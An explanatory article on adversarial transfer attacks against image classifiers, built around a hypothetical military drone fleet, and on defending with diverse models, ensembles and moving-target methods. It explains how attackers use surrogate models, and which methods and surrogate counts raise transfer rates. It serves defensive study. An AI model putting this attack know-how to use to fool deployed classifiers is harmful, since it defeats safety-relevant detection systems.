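# Model diversity, ensembles and moving-target defenses against transfer attacks

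## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and the idea of varying models

Model diversity, as a security measure, means using several machine-learning models that do the same task but differ internally, so that an input designed to make one of them fail is less likely to work on the others. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Someone has deliberately altered it so that a model misclassifies it, although its true content is unchanged. In the RAND Corporation study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) describe a well-known case in which a special surface pattern on a 3D-printed turtle caused an image-recognition program to classify the turtle as a rifle.

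The weakness arises because training favors any pattern in the data that helps to produce right answers, whether or not a person would think it relevant. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a program that separates wolves from huskies by the presence of snow in the picture. The rule works on most photographs, but anyone who discovers it can add a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky and get the answer "wolf".

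Suppose an army flies 200 small drones, each with a camera and an identical copy of one model that detects vehicles and classifies them by type. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA, the US military's research agency, advised bidders to expect a similar setup, with "small" models aboard a drone that classify sensor data, and no generative AI. An opponent wants his trucks to go unrecognized or to be classified as farm tractors. If he finds a paint pattern that fools the model on one drone, it should fool the model on all of them.

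### How a transfer attack runs

An image recognition model computes its answer using many numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Anyone who has the parameters can calculate how much the model's error on a given picture would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These values form the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the error fastest. By changing the picture in that direction, an attacker can make the model answer incorrectly where it had been right.

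Researchers set a limit, called the perturbation budget, on how much an attacker may alter the picture, since otherwise he could replace the truck with a picture of a cow. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the rule is ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget and the bars denote the chosen measure of change. Researchers commonly measure the largest change to any single pixel and set ε to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which a viewer will hardly notice. For a sticker or a painted patch, the budget is an area, and the attacker may use any colors but only inside that area.

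In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters. An attacker without them cannot compute the target's gradient but can compute the gradient of another model. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a briefing by a researcher at the US Army Cyber Institute, describes this kind of attack, called a transfer attack, in three steps. The attacker builds or obtains a stand-in for the real system, called a surrogate, creates the altered input on the surrogate, and then presents that input to the real system, hoping the effect carries over. Transfer attacks work often enough to matter, because models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns.

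Bastian's briefing includes a test of the idea on face matching. A ResNet-50 neural network served as the deployed system, and a DenseNet-121, which has a different design, served as the attacker's surrogate. The two were trained on non-overlapping parts of a large collection of face photographs. Across 100,000 pairs of images, attacks built on the DenseNet-121 still substantially reduced the ResNet-50's performance.

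Some papers on transfer attacks report the transfer rate, which is the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. If 100 altered pictures fool the opponent's own model and 40 of those also fool the drones' model, the transfer rate is 40 percent. Other papers report clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under a stated attack. Transfer rates and robust accuracy can't be converted into each other, because robust accuracy is also lowered by pictures the model would have got wrong without any attack.

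### What the opponent can reach

Bastian sorts opponents by their access to the target. In the white-box case, the opponent has the model's internals, for instance because he broke into the code base, decompiled the software, or worked out which open-source components the developers used. In the black-box case, he can submit inputs and observe the outputs but cannot see the parameters. In the "hidden box" case, he has no direct access and can only guess what kind of system the other side uses from how it conducts its surveillance.

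Bastian classifies the capture of a hardened device, one whose makers have restricted access to its contents, as black-box rather than white-box access. Someone who captures a hardened drone can show it as many pictures of trucks as he likes, unobserved, and record its answers. If the hardening fails and he extracts the software, he gains white-box access to the entire fleet, because all 200 drones carry the same model.

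Developers often start from a published open-source model and continue training it on their own pictures. An opponent who identifies the published model can download it and use it as a surrogate closely related to the target, without capturing a drone. He has the model the developers started from but not the drones' model itself, so his access is somewhere between white-box and black-box. Opponents can also buy products to study. Hoffman cites a report that a unit of the Chinese military was buying foreign antivirus products, probably to find ways of defeating them.

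The meaning of "black-box" varies. Many papers use it for any attack by someone who lacks the target's parameters, whether or not the attacker can query the target, and Bastian does the same in discussing the face-matching test. This wider sense is more useful for transfer attacks, which need no queries, as long as one also states whether the attacker could query the target.

### Why copies are a problem, and five ways to vary them

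Identical copies share every weakness. A pattern that fools one of the 200 drones therefore fools them all, and an opponent can test it beforehand on the one he shot down. Model diversity is meant to make a pattern that works on that drone less likely to work on the others.

How much varying the models could help depends on the number of variants and how often attacks transfer between them. Suppose the fleet's 200 drones are divided equally among K variants, which are different models that do the same task and fly on separate drones. Suppose also that an altered input always fools the variant the opponent captured, and fools each of the others at transfer rate t. The average share of the fleet that it fools is then 1/K + (1 − 1/K)t. With four variants and a transfer rate of 20 percent, the input fools 80 drones. At a transfer rate of 90 percent it fools 185, so the army gains little from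 building and maintaining four models. Even with twenty variants, it would still fool 181 at that rate. The share never falls below t however many variants there are, so having models that fail differently matters more than having many of them.

Different models may well fail in the same way. Hoffman recommends diversity as a matter of policy, but warns that differently trained models may learn the same false cues. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point with the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor (laser, radar and camera) failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among the three would have failed as well.

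Engineers have tried five main ways of varying models. Each keeps something different from the opponent.

| Method | How it works on the drones | What the opponent does not know or hold |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Every drone runs several models and combines their outputs | A single model whose error settles the answer. A captured drone does contain all the models |
| Random choice | Every drone carries several models and picks one by chance for each picture | Which model will answer the next picture |
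| Per-platform variants | Each drone, or group of drones, carries its own model | The models on the drones he has not captured |
| Secret keys | A secret value changes how the model processes its input | The key, even if he knows the design and the training data |
| Replacement over time | New models take the place of old ones across the fleet | The current model. What he captured last month is out of date |

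A set of models that vote is an ensemble, and the models in it are its members. Random choice and replacement are both moving-target defenses, which change the model that answers, either between inputs or over time. In an adaptive attack, the opponent knows the defense and designs the attack to get around it. This is the test that counts, since a defense can look strong merely because nobody has tried to get around it. Hoffman reports that in early 2020 one group of researchers defeated 13 published defenses, each of which had been published with its own tests against attack. In a collusion attack, the opponent uses several captured or purchased variants at once to build an input against a variant he does not have.

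The alternative to diversity is to harden the one model that everybody carries, chiefly through adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Hoffman explains that hardening tends to reduce accuracy on clean inputs because some of the fragile patterns it removes were useful. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies report written for the US Air Force, adds that nobody yet understands the size of this trade-off, and that defenses built against known attacks do not work against new ones. An army can combine hardening with diversity, but if it fields 200 copies of the same hardened model, an attack that defeats one will defeat them all.

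### How serious the threat is

Whether varying models is worth the money depends on how likely the attacks are. In December 2022 the RAND team concluded, mostly on practical grounds, that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

One difficulty for an attacker is delivering the attack. Many laboratory attacks change the pixels of a digital picture. To do that to a military sensor, the opponent must first break into the network behind it, and with that access he could do more harm in other ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that he must change the physical scene. They designed printed patterns with full knowledge of the three detection models under test, fixed them to a Jeep, and filmed it from a drone as it drove around a patch of desert and scrub. When they inserted such patterns digitally, detection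 fell almost to zero. In the field, the patterns confused the models at low altitude but stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. RAND estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from the distances at which surveillance aircraft operate.

RAND also calculated that a moving vehicle whose patch worked 99 percent of the time would still be detected once every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video. This assumes that the model's errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

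Simpler tricks often worked better than adversarial attacks. A program that identified speakers from voice recordings with 82 percent accuracy dropped to 70 percent under a sophisticated adversarial attack, and to 32 percent when the recording's sampling rate was lowered. Patterns that fool a camera have no effect on radar, but small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar detector's mean average precision (a standard measure that runs to 100) from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on images that included reflectors brought it back to 56. An attacker's method can therefore quickly stop working once the defender discovers it.

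RAND's remaining reason is that the attacks require a great deal of knowledge, but its own experiment suggests otherwise. The team trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and attacked it with five levels of knowledge. The classifier's accuracy was 73 percent before the attacks. An attacker with the exact model cut it to 8 percent, and one who knew the training data and the design but had to train a surrogate cut it to 10 percent, about the same as random guessing. Attackers who knew only the data or only the design cut it to 15 or 16 percent, and one who knew neither cut it to 18 percent, ten percentage points above the result with the exact model. Zhang and colleagues warn that the set-up is a simple illustration. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that any surrogate trained on such pictures closely resembles the target. Pictures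 of military vehicles from military sensors are harder to obtain, so a lack of knowledge might hinder an attacker more in that setting.

The reply to RAND starts from the fact that any estimate of the danger assumes an opponent with a given amount of knowledge, and that amount can change suddenly. The National Academies committee first found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. Later in the same chapter, it conceded that such attacks may still succeed, because an opponent can build them on a more accessible model and transfer them. A captured drone or a published base model could give an opponent such a model. In a briefing seven months before the RAND report, Bastian had already judged adversarial attacks "well within the capability of a well-resourced adversary".

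The reply does not undermine the Jeep result, though, because knowledge does not make a patch any larger. That attacker had full knowledge and still failed above 100 feet. The result is more reassuring for the high-flying surveillance drones RAND had in mind than for a small drone that descends to inspect or strike a vehicle, since it passes through the heights at which the patterns worked. Quick repair also helps less when a whole fleet runs copies of the same model. RAND estimated that developing a fix would take days to weeks, after a detection phase that depends partly on luck, and every drone has the same blind spot until the fix arrives. The study covered only concealment and left decoys, which make a model detect targets that are not there, to later work.

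More recent assessments have not settled the matter. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) largely agrees with RAND; academic attacks may fail in real conditions, and an opponent with access to the computers will often find an ordinary cyberattack more practical. But an intruder who can reach the model can also copy it, and a copy is the best surrogate. The program page for DARPA's *SABER*, the project for which the agency was advising bidders, describes the operational risks as "largely unknown" because nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which its European arm wrote for the British Foreign Office and published in September, is graver than the 2022 study. Working from five scenarios, RAND finds that adversarial attacks may shift the balance toward offense,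 and that a military may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. The scenarios explore the consequences of attacks, but the study includes no new measurements of how often they would succeed.

Measurements may come from SABER, which Bastian now manages. The program is to assemble a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to test them, and have it attack autonomous ground and air vehicles. DARPA plans to vary the team's access from white box through gray and black to hidden box, which would show on real equipment what RAND could only illustrate with tiny images. The work is at an early stage. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools for the program. DARPA has told bidders that SABER's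 focus is assessing vulnerabilities, not defense, so evidence on whether varied models hold up better than copies has to come from elsewhere, for now mainly from academic experiments.

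## Why an attack built on one model works on another

How much a defender gains by varying its models depends on why attacks transfer. To explain transfer, researchers have studied the gradients of the original and target models, the range of input changes that fool each one, and the patterns both learn from their training data.

### Gradient alignment

The simplest explanation starts from what a small change to a picture does to a model's error. Let L(x) be the error of the drones' model on a picture x, g its gradient there, and δ the attacker's change, listed pixel by pixel. If the change is small,

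L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g·δ is the inner product: multiply each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel and add up the results. Mathematicians call this a first-order approximation, because it treats the error as a straight slope.

An attacker who has the drones' model gets the largest rise by moving along g. Without it, he has only the gradient of his surrogate, s, and moves along that instead. Suppose the perturbation budget limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to ε. His change is then δ = ε s/‖s‖, and the error of the drones' model rises by about

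ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With the drones' own gradient he would have achieved a rise of ε‖g‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that carries over. At a cosine of 0.25, the attacker gets a quarter of the rise, or needs four times the budget to get all of it. If the budget limits each pixel separately, he moves every pixel by ε in the direction the surrogate's gradient indicates. Each pixel on which the two gradients agree about the direction then adds to the error of the drones' model, and each pixel on which they disagree subtracts from it.

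*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) combined a theoretical analysis with experiments on many linear and non-linear classifiers. It concluded that transfer depends mainly on the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. The target's vulnerability corresponds to ‖g‖ in the formula. A model whose error climbs steeply is easy to fool using any surrogate whose gradient points in roughly the right direction. Hardening a model reduces ‖g‖ and diversity reduces the cosine, so a defender benefits from combining them.

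The surrogate's complexity affects the direction of s. A very flexible surrogate fits quirks of its own training, so part of its gradient points toward weaknesses that no other model has. One that is too simple misses weaknesses that other models share. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, found signs of both effects when they varied a cap on the size of the weights in small neural networks. Average accuracy under attack was 92 percent with the tightest cap, 78 percent with a looser one and 80 percent with the loosest, so the attack worked best with a cap in between.

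The approximation holds only near the original picture, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This can make them more specific to the surrogate. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a ten-step attack built on a ResNet-50 fooled that network 99.6 percent of the time but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, only 7.5 percent of the time. The one-step version fooled the ResNet-50 only 49.2 percent of the time but fooled the transformer more often, 11.9 percent of the time.

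### Near-equal models

A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the approximation is exact. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* to prove how transfer depends on how similar the models are. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that do a task almost equally well.

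In their setup, the correct answer y is either +1 or −1, and a model with weights w gives the score w·x. The margin, y(w·x), is positive if the answer is right. An attacker has the best model in the set, with weights ŵ, and moves every input by a length η in the direction that hurts ŵ most. Hsu and colleagues prove that the margin of any other model w then becomes

y(w·x) − η ‖w‖ cos(w, ŵ)

How much an attack increases a model's error depends on how error is measured. Under exponential loss, the error on an input is e raised to minus the margin. For weights of length 1, an attack of size η multiplies total error by e raised to η cos(w, ŵ). At η = 1, the attack multiplies the error of the model it was built on by 2.7 and that of a model at a cosine of 0.5 by 1.6, and leaves that of a perpendicular model unchanged. Hsu and colleagues warn that variants with parallel decision boundaries offer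 little protection because they have the same weights, even though they disagree on some inputs.

Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, have no weights to compare, so the researchers measured how often two trees disagree. Two models' error rates on attacked inputs can differ by at most the share of those inputs they answer differently. If an attack makes one tree wrong on 100 inputs, another tree that answers 30 of them differently can be right on at most those 30.

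For each of six public datasets, on subjects such as credit and criminal reoffending, Hsu and colleagues built between about 100,000 and 1.5 million decision trees that performed almost equally well. They attacked the best tree in each set and tested the others on the same altered inputs. Trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree on ordinary inputs generally resisted better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in four datasets. The correlation was weaker in the other two, where some trees gave exactly the same answers as the attacked tree on ordinary inputs but still did well under attack. Comparing models on ordinary inputs is therefore an imperfect way to predict whether an attack on one will work on another.

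Their test on neural networks is less direct. The researchers attacked the best network with increasing strength and, at each strength, searched the set for the network that did best on the altered data. The stronger the attack, the less that network's answers on the original data resembled those of the attacked network. This fits the theorem, but the networks had only two to four layers of 8 to 20 units and worked on small tables of numbers. The researchers also chose the best-performing network after seeing the attack, which an army choosing its variants in advance cannot do.

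A further test used ten image classifiers trained on photographs of animals, all 97 percent accurate on clean pictures. An attack on one of them, limited to 8 brightness steps out of 255, cut its accuracy to 44 percent and that of the other nine to 62 percent on average. The other nine therefore lost about two-thirds as much accuracy as the target, although Hsu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer. The ten classifiers shared one large pretrained network and differed only in smaller parts added to it, as a fleet's variants would if the developers built them all from one published model.

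### Overlapping adversarial subspaces

The gradient gives only the best direction for an attack, but many other directions also work. In 2017 Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied the full set of these directions, called the model's adversarial subspace. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) summarize the result in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. The more dimensions two models' adversarial subspaces have, the more likely they are to intersect, and a change to the input that lies in the intersection fools both models.

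The number of dimensions depends heavily on the attacker's budget. If the budget is k times what he needs when moving straight along the gradient, he can succeed in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 1/k. At most k² mutually perpendicular directions can meet this condition, because the squares of their cosines cannot add up to more than 1. With three times the necessary budget, he has up to nine perpendicular directions that fool the model, and with ten times, up to a hundred. Two models can therefore share some of these directions even if their gradients are quite different.

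A single change to an input can lower the scores of two classifiers even when their gradients are perpendicular. Suppose each classifier takes two numbers as input and labels the input "truck" if its score is positive. Classifier A has weights (1, 1), so it adds the two numbers. Classifier B has weights (1, −1), so it subtracts the second from the first. The attacker may change each number by at most e. The best attack on A lowers both numbers by e, which reduces A's score by 2e but leaves B's unchanged because the two changes cancel out. If the attacker instead lowers only the first number by e, both scores fall by e.

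Suppose both classifiers give a particular truck a score of 1. The attacker can fool A alone once e exceeds 0.5, and both at once when e exceeds 1. The perpendicular gradients double the change he needs but don't prevent the attack.

The same holds for models with many inputs. If two models have gradients of equal length at an angle θ, and the budget limits the overall length of the change, the attacker can move in the direction halfway between the gradients. This raises each model's error by cos(θ/2) times as much as an attack on that model alone would. The fraction is 71 percent when the gradients are perpendicular, 50 percent when they are 120 degrees apart, and zero only when they point in opposite directions. For n such models with mutually perpendicular gradients, the fraction is 1/√n, so matching the effect of a separate attack on each model takes twice the budget for four models and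 five times the budget for twenty-five.

Kariyappa and Qureshi describe a cosine of −1 between the gradients of two models as ideal. For larger groups, they measure alignment by the highest cosine between any two members, which they call coherence, and they built a method for training ensembles around it. Three models cannot all have opposite gradients, because if the gradients of B and C both point opposite to A's, they point in the same direction as each other.

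### Why accurate models can hardly be opposed

Even two models cannot have opposed gradients everywhere if both are accurate. For example, if two linear models of the kind in Hsu's theorem have weights w and −w, they give opposite answers to every input, so when one is right 95 percent of the time, the other is right 5 percent of the time.

Because a neural network's gradient varies from picture to picture, two accurate networks may have opposed gradients at particular pictures, or in directions that have little to do with the difference between the classes, but not as a general rule. If a photograph of a truck changes step by step into a photograph of a tractor, any accurate model must start out confident that it shows a truck and end up confident that it does not. Both models' errors, measured against the answer "truck", must therefore rise overall along the same path. If their gradients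 were opposed all the way, one model's error would fall wherever the other's rose.

A 2021 theorem by Zhuolin Yang and colleagues, restated by Yao and colleagues, gives a similar result for models' answers instead of their gradients. Suppose each of two models is wrong on at most a share r of ordinary inputs, and the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between ordinary and attacked inputs. The models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 2r of ordinary inputs. The attack can raise that share by at most ρ, so the models disagree on at most 2r + ρ of attacked inputs. If r is 5 percent and ρ is 10 percent, they disagree on at most 20 percent.

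The bound is too weak to support the conclusion of Yao and colleagues that a successful attack on one accurate model is highly likely to succeed on another. If an attack makes a 95-percent-accurate model wrong on 60 percent of pictures without changing their true content, the attacker must be producing pictures that are rare in ordinary data, and ρ is at least 55 percent. Under the bound, the two models could then disagree on up to 65 percent of the attacked pictures, so the other model could be right on every picture that fooled the first. The theorem shows that accurate models agree on pictures resembling the ordinary ones, but it does not explain why they so often share mistakes on adversarial examples.

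### Shared features

The third explanation concerns the training data. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, which they called non-robust features. These patterns help a model predict the right answer, but a small change to the picture can reverse them. The snow in Hoffman's wolf and husky example is a crude case. Others may be textures too faint for a person to notice. Models trained on similar data tend to find the same useful patterns, so a change that reverses one of them misleads all the models that rely on it.

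In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a model misclassified them, relabeled each picture with the wrong class the model had given it, and trained a new model on the result. The training set looked mislabeled to a person, yet the new model classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify unaltered pictures.

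The explanation fits Bastian's face-matching test, in which the two networks were trained on different pictures of the same kind. It could also explain why attacks on one of Hsu's ten animal classifiers did so much damage to the others, since all ten drew their features from one pretrained network. But shared data cannot be the whole reason. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer did the same classification task, yet attacks were much less effective when transferred between them. Even an attack designed to transfer better fooled the ResNet-50 97.5 percent of the time but the transformer only 46.3 percent. A network's design also affects which of the available patterns it uses.

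All three explanations attribute transfer to something the two models have in common, and all imply that a surrogate works better the more it resembles the target. They are compatible, since shared features may be the cause, and aligned gradients and overlapping subspaces measurable signs of it. Gradient alignment is easy to compute, but it describes what happens at a single image and doesn't explain why the gradients align. The subspace explanation adds that attacks can transfer even when the two models' best attack directions differ, provided the perturbation budget is large enough. The feature explanation addresses the cause but gives no formula for how much will transfer between two particular models.

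The explanations also point to different remedies. If aligned gradients are an accident of training, developers can add a penalty that pushes them apart, as Kariyappa and Qureshi do. If the models align because the data contains a limited number of useful patterns, the penalty may drive some models away from those patterns and reduce their clean accuracy. Giving the variants different data would then make more sense, for instance by training one on ordinary pictures and another on infrared. The two-classifier example also suggests that pushing gradients apart will not be enough by itself, and a test on separately deployed variants found that it was not.

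### Attacks built on several surrogates

An attacker with several surrogates can look for a change that raises their average error, hoping it will also work on a model he does not have. Yao and colleagues analyze how far such an attack falls short of the best possible one. They define the transferability error of an altered picture as the average error that the best possible alteration would cause across all the models training could have produced, minus the average error that this alteration causes across the same models. The smaller the transferability error, the better the attack transfers.

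Let f be a model's answer, f̄ the average answer over all these models, and y the correct answer. If one measures error as (f − y)², the average error splits into two parts, and

transferability error = (highest possible average error) − (f̄ − y)² − (variance of f)

Yao and colleagues call (f̄ − y)² the vulnerability, because it grows as the attack moves the average answer away from the truth. They call the variance the diversity, because it measures how much the models' answers differ on the altered picture. Both terms reduce the transferability error, so Yao and colleagues advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

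Suppose the correct answer is +1, every model answers either +1 or −1, and the attack fools a share p of them. The vulnerability is 4p², the diversity is 4p(1 − p), and they add up to 4p. If the attack fools half the models, each term equals 1. If it fools 90 percent, vulnerability is 3.24 and diversity is 0.36. If it fools them all, vulnerability is 4 and diversity is zero. The two terms therefore cannot both be as large as possible, a trade-off that Yao and colleagues acknowledge. This may be one reason why some attack designers look for surrogates that differ, while others smooth out the differences between their surrogates' gradients.

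The case for varied surrogates rests more on a second result, an upper bound on the transferability error. The bound is tighter when there are more surrogates, when their parameters depend less on one another, and when the surrogates are simpler. A main part of the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of surrogates, so halving it takes four times as many surrogates.

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks that differed in type, depth, training images and regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple). They used these networks as surrogates to attack a larger one, a ResNet-18, on three public sets of small images. Attacks that used more surrogates, up to 18 at once, fooled the ResNet-18 more often. But the diversity term was only about a tenth the size of the error in one set of tests, and about a hundredth the size of the vulnerability term in another,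 on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain came from the attack's effect on the average answer. The experiments give stronger support for collecting more surrogates than for choosing diverse ones.

Hsu and colleagues seem to find the opposite for decision trees. They chose up to ten trees that differed as much as possible and searched exhaustively for alterations that worked on all of them. The more trees they attacked together, the more accurate those trees remained. But they tested the attack on the same trees they had built it for, whereas Yao and colleagues tested theirs on a network outside the group. Building an attack on more models may therefore make it weaker against each of those models but stronger against one the attacker doesn't have.

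Yao and colleagues also suggest that defenders train ensembles for both low error and high diversity, though they leave testing this to further work. Diversity lowers the error of a group of models that combine their outputs. Suppose three members answer +1, +1 and −1 when the correct answer is +1. Their average squared error is 1.33 and their variance is 0.89. The squared error of their averaged answer is the difference, 0.44, and that answer still has the correct sign. Yao and colleagues warn that low error and high diversity conflict. An ensemble that fits attacked inputs very closely tends to lose its diversity, while one pushed too far toward diversity may fit them badly.

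This benefit depends on combining the models' answers. If the same three models run on three separate drones, nothing averages out the wrong answer, and the attack fools one drone in three. The relevant measure for such a fleet is p, the share of variants that the attack fools.

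## How far transfer falls when architecture, training data or sensor differ

Measured transfer rates between image classifiers range from about 5 percent to nearly 100 percent. They depend on the attack and on how much the surrogate differs from the target in architecture (how a network arranges its calculations), training data, or the sensor that captures the images. Rates between different architectures that looked low in 2021 have since risen steeply, on similar models and with the same perturbation budget, because researchers have found better attacks.

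### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, slides small filters across the image, so each early calculation depends on a few neighboring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and calculates how strongly each patch should affect the others, however far apart they are.

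Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer between the families. They used eight models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of tiny pictures in a hundred categories, and seven models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each pair, they chose 1,000 pictures that both models classified correctly, ran three attacks on one model (the surrogate), and recorded how often the most successful attack fooled the other model. Each pixel could change by at most about 8 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR, or about 16 on ImageNet. The transfer rate is a share of all 1,000 pictures, including any that failed to fool the surrogate. This makes little difference, because two of the three attacks fooled the surrogates at least 94 percent of the time.

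Retraining the same design gave almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, an attack built on a separately trained copy of the target fooled the target between 86 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the design. Changing the network's size helped only slightly more. On ImageNet, attacks built on a ResNet-50 fooled the deeper ResNet-152 87 percent of the time, and attacks built on a 12-layer transformer fooled a 24-layer one 89 percent of the time. If the army's four variants were four sizes of ResNet with a transfer rate of 87 percent, a pattern that fools the captured variant would fool about 181 of the 200 drones.

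Attacks that crossed from one family to the other did much worse. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on a ResNet-56 fooled the three pure transformers only 5 to 9 percent of the time. On ImageNet, attacks built on a ResNet-50 fooled the transformers 19 to 25 percent of the time, while attacks built on the transformers fooled the two ResNets 23 to 44 percent of the time. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, a second study from 2021, reports the same imbalance and gives a possible reason, which is that transformers rely less on fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel. An attack on a transformer presumably has to change coarser patterns, which convolutional networks also use.

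The imbalance matters to a fleet because the army cannot choose which drone the opponent shoots down. Suppose 100 drones carry the ResNet-50 and 100 carry the 24-layer transformer. At the rates Mahmood and colleagues measured, an opponent who captures a ResNet drone can fool 119 drones on average, and an opponent who captures a transformer drone can fool 144.

Attacks do not always transfer well between models of the same family. On ImageNet, attacks made on one of two Big Transfer models, convolutional networks of the same type but different sizes, fooled the other only 25 percent of the time in one direction and 28 percent in the other. Changing the picture size reduced transfer more than doubling the number of layers did. Between two 24-layer transformers of the same design, attacks transferred 65 percent of the time from the model using pictures 224 pixels wide to the one using pictures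 512 pixels wide, and 43 percent of the time in the other direction. The reduction may be smaller for several later attacks, which compute gradients on resized copies of the picture.

### Stronger attacks at the same budget

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues can be compared with the ImageNet figures from 2021 because both use a budget of 16 brightness steps and 1,000 pictures. Most of the benchmark's attacks use a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets include three other convolutional networks and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The success rate is the share of all altered pictures that the target gets wrong.

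A widely used attack adds momentum to the ten-step method, so each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. When built on the ResNet-50, it fooled the other convolutional networks 37 to 58 percent of the time. The table compares its results on the transformers, in percent, with those of weaker and stronger attacks.

| Attack | Surrogate | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
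| Plain ten-step attack | One ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| With momentum | One ResNet-50 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| With momentum | Four convolutional networks | 32.2 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 65.3 |
| MEF | One ResNet-50 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| OPS | One ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 |

MEF searches for perturbations that keep the surrogate's error high even when the perturbations change slightly. OPS combines gradients from many transformed versions of the same image. Both methods make the attack less dependent on quirks of the ResNet-50 surrogate, and the resulting perturbations work almost as well on the transformers as on the surrogate.

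At the same budget, the success rate of attacks transferred from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer has risen from the 19 to 25 percent that Mahmood and colleagues found to more than 90 percent. In the fleet divided between a ResNet and a transformer, the opponent with the captured ResNet would now fool about 191 drones instead of 119. The low rates of 2021 reflected the particular attacks used as much as the models. Wang and colleagues also found that several newly published attacks do no better than older ones, and had looked better because their inventors compared them with weak baselines. Testing a defense with one of those attacks will make it look stronger than it is.

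An adversarially trained model in the benchmark was still harder to fool, misclassifying 61 percent of the OPS pictures when every ordinary model misclassified more than 90 percent. It also misclassified about 40 percent under each of the three weakest attacks. The similar error rates across those attacks suggest that the model would have misclassified many of the pictures without any attack, so OPS may have added only about 20 percentage points.

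These attacks succeed if the target gives any wrong answer. An opponent who needs his trucks classified as farm tractors must use a targeted attack, which is harder. OPS made the ViT model give the chosen answer only 13 percent of the time, but it reached 45 percent on the adversarially trained model. Another attack, L2T, reached 42 percent on ViT and 94 percent on Visformer, but only 0.2 percent on the adversarially trained model. The best attack therefore depends on the target, and an opponent who cannot query the drones may not know which one to use.

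### What extra surrogates add

In the table, the momentum attack roughly doubled its success on the transformers when it used four convolutional networks as surrogates instead of one. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how far this gain continues as more surrogates are added. They used 64 public image classifiers of many designs as surrogates and seven others, including Swin transformers and two convolutional designs, as targets. They attacked 100 pictures, allowed a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255, and counted an attack as successful only if the target gave a chosen wrong answer such as "car" or "ship".

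With T surrogates, the success rate followed

success rate = α log T + C

where α and C are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. C varied with the target, the attack settings and the chosen wrong answer, while α was the same for targets of the same architecture. Because the rate grows with the logarithm, each doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same amount. Going from one surrogate to 64 takes six doublings, so if it adds 30 points in all, each doubling adds 5. The step from one surrogate to two is then worth as much as the step from 32 to 64. The formula must break down eventually, since a success rate cannot pass 100 percent, and with few surrogates the results varied a lot according to which ones the researchers happened to pick.

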